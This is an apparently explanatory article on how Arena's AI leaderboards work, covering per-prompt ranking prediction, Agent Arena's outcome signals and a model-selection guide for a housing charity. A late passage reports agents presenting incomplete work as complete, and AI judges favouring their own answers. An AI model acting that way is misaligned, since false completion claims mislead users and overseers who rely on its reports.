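That isn't surprising, because a code completion of a few lines has no room for the headings, friendly tone or long explanations that people judge in a chat. It has to fit the code before and after the cursor and arrive before the programmer finishes typing the line. A model that explains code well in Text Arena wins no votes for that in an editor.

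Image-generation scores usually can't be compared with text scores. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's text-to-image ranking in 11th place in November 2026, with 1,296 points. IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B model has a similar score of 1,306 in Text Arena. Seedream makes pictures and Granite writes text, so they never face the same opponents, and no shared model can link the two scales.

### Predicting a ranking for one prompt

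Reweighting votes by topic, as in Jung and colleagues' tool, requires someone to sort prompts into categories first. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, by Frick and colleagues, goes further and predicts a separate ranking for each prompt. They trained a language model on Chatbot Arena votes to read a prompt and give every competing model a score for it. For a prompt z, the prediction is

P(A beats B on z) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(z) − a(z)))

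This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores that depend on the prompt. The researchers train the language model until its predicted probabilities match the real votes as closely as possible. The model can learn, for example, that one competitor is strong on legal questions and weak on letters, even if nobody has labelled the prompts.

The scores are useful for routing, which means sending each prompt to the model most likely to do well on it. In January 2025, a router that Frick and colleagues built this way reached first place on Chatbot Arena, so the predictions must have contained information about what Arena's voters liked. In February 2026, Arena released its own router, Max, based on more than 5 million votes.

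An organisation could also use the method to predict a ranking for its own work. Imagine a housing charity that answers tenants' emails. A third of its prompts are legal questions, on which model A is predicted to lead model B by 300 points, and two-thirds are requests for letters, on which A trails by 100. A should win 85% of the first group and 36% of the second. The average is

1/3 × 85% + 2/3 × 36% = 52%

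which is a lead of about 16 points. Averaging the scores instead would give a lead of 33 points, twice as much. Win rates are the right thing to average because a very large lead on one kind of prompt can't win more than 100% of those battles.

The charity still couldn't rely on this result alone. The predictor estimates how Arena's voters would vote, and they may overlook a wrong repair deadline that the charity's lawyer would notice. The charity's prompts may also differ from Arena's, for example if staff attach a 40-page tenancy agreement. The predictor would still produce a score, but the score would be based on few similar votes.

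The method also cannot rank a model that has no votes, such as one the charity has fine-tuned. If the charity gave its models web search or access to its case files, their answers would change, but a predictor trained on Text Arena votes would still give the same ranking because the prompts would be the same. The charity could check the predictions by judging some answers itself and counting how often the predicted winner was better.

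### What the agent rankings measure

A visitor to Agent Arena gives a job to one AI agent instead of judging a battle. The job might be building a website or researching a purchase, and the platform randomly chooses the agent's model. People gave Agent Arena 160,480 tasks in one week of 2026. According to Arena, 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research and lookup.

Arena then measures what happened. When the ranking opened in June 2026, it combined five signals. By 18 November, Arena had reduced them to four, each counting equally:

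- whether the user's last verdict was that the task was done;
- whether the user praised the agent more than they complained;
- whether the agent responded well to corrections;
- how reliably it ran commands on a computer.

For each signal, a model's result is its average outcome minus the average for all models. Arena combines these results into a figure it calls net improvement. Because Arena assigns models at random, differences in users and tasks should even out, so this method is a fair way to estimate a model's effect on the measured outcomes.

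The zero point moves here too. If three models complete 50%, 60% and 70% of tasks, the average is 60% and the best model scores +10. Adding a fourth model that completes 80% raises the average to 65% and lowers the previous leader's score to +5, although its completion rate and its lead over the other two haven't changed.

Agent results can look very different from Text Arena's. In the November tables, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) was first among agents with a net improvement of 27.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) with 19.1%. Fable was seventh in Text Arena at the same setting. Gemini 4 Neon (High) was third in both.

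We can't convert net improvement into Arena points because the two measure different things. A battle shows which of two answers a person preferred. An agent session shows whether one person was satisfied with one agent, but not whether another agent would have done better. Command failures don't measure preference. A model can also gain on one signal and lose on another, so two models with the same total may have very different faults.

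The definitions of the signals also affect the ranking. Until 30 September 2026, the signal for corrections counted only what happened after a user had corrected the agent. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and getting things right the first time earned no credit. The signal for commands had a similar flaw until 12 October, when Arena began using an AI judge to decide whether each command had failed and why. Many models changed position as a result. Agent scores from before and after these changes shouldn't be compared, even for the same model.

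AI judges can find errors a user would never see, but they are also biased. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. This bias matters more when they judge quality than when they check for a failed command, which leaves an error message. Since July 2026, Arena has also published automatic scores, called AutoEval, for new models that don't yet have enough human votes. These scores are best treated as forecasts of the human vote.

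User approval can also be mistaken. Arena found that agents occasionally presented incomplete work as complete. A user who doesn't notice may mark the task as done, which raises the model's score. Arena counts false claims of completion in a separate ranking, so it helps to check both rankings when choosing an agent.

### Choosing a model for a particular use

The housing charity could use arena results to make a shortlist and then test the models on its own work.

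1. Describe the job. The charity lists its typical prompts, the languages and tools involved, its budget, and the mistakes it can't accept, such as a wrong legal deadline.

2. Find the closest ranking. Letters belong in Text Arena, and questions about current rules belong in Search Arena. A narrow category is better than an overall ranking if it has enough votes. WebDev, for example, separates single-file pages from larger React applications, and Agent Arena has rankings by type of task.

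3. Make a shortlist from the rank spreads, not just the top three. Models whose scores are nearly equal should stay in, and so should much cheaper ones. On Arena's list of models by price, GLM 5.3 Flash scores 1,475 at $0.21 per million tokens, and Claude Fable 5 (High) scores 1,506 at $40. The cheap model should win about 46% of the votes between them for roughly a 190th of the price.

4. Match the setup. The charity should test each model with the reasoning setting, instructions and tools it plans to use. For agents, this includes the harness, the software that gives the model its tools. When Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and harnesses, it found that the harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar.

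5. Run a blind test. Staff collect about 200 real prompts, remove personal details, and compare the answers in random order without the models' names. For each pair, they record which answer is better and whether each one is good enough to send. Someone who knows housing law checks the facts separately.

6. Decide how to read the results before seeing them. With 200 decisive judgments, the margin of error on a win rate is about 7 percentage points, so a model that wins 54% isn't clearly better. The charity might choose the cheapest model that makes no serious mistakes and isn't clearly worse than the best. If none of a model's 200 answers has a wrong deadline, its true error rate is probably below 1.5%. A service that needs a lower rate has to check more answers.

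7. Keep the prompts and answers, and repeat the test when the developer updates the model or the charity changes its tools. Staff should judge some of the old answers again alongside the new ones, because their own standards may have risen in the meantime.
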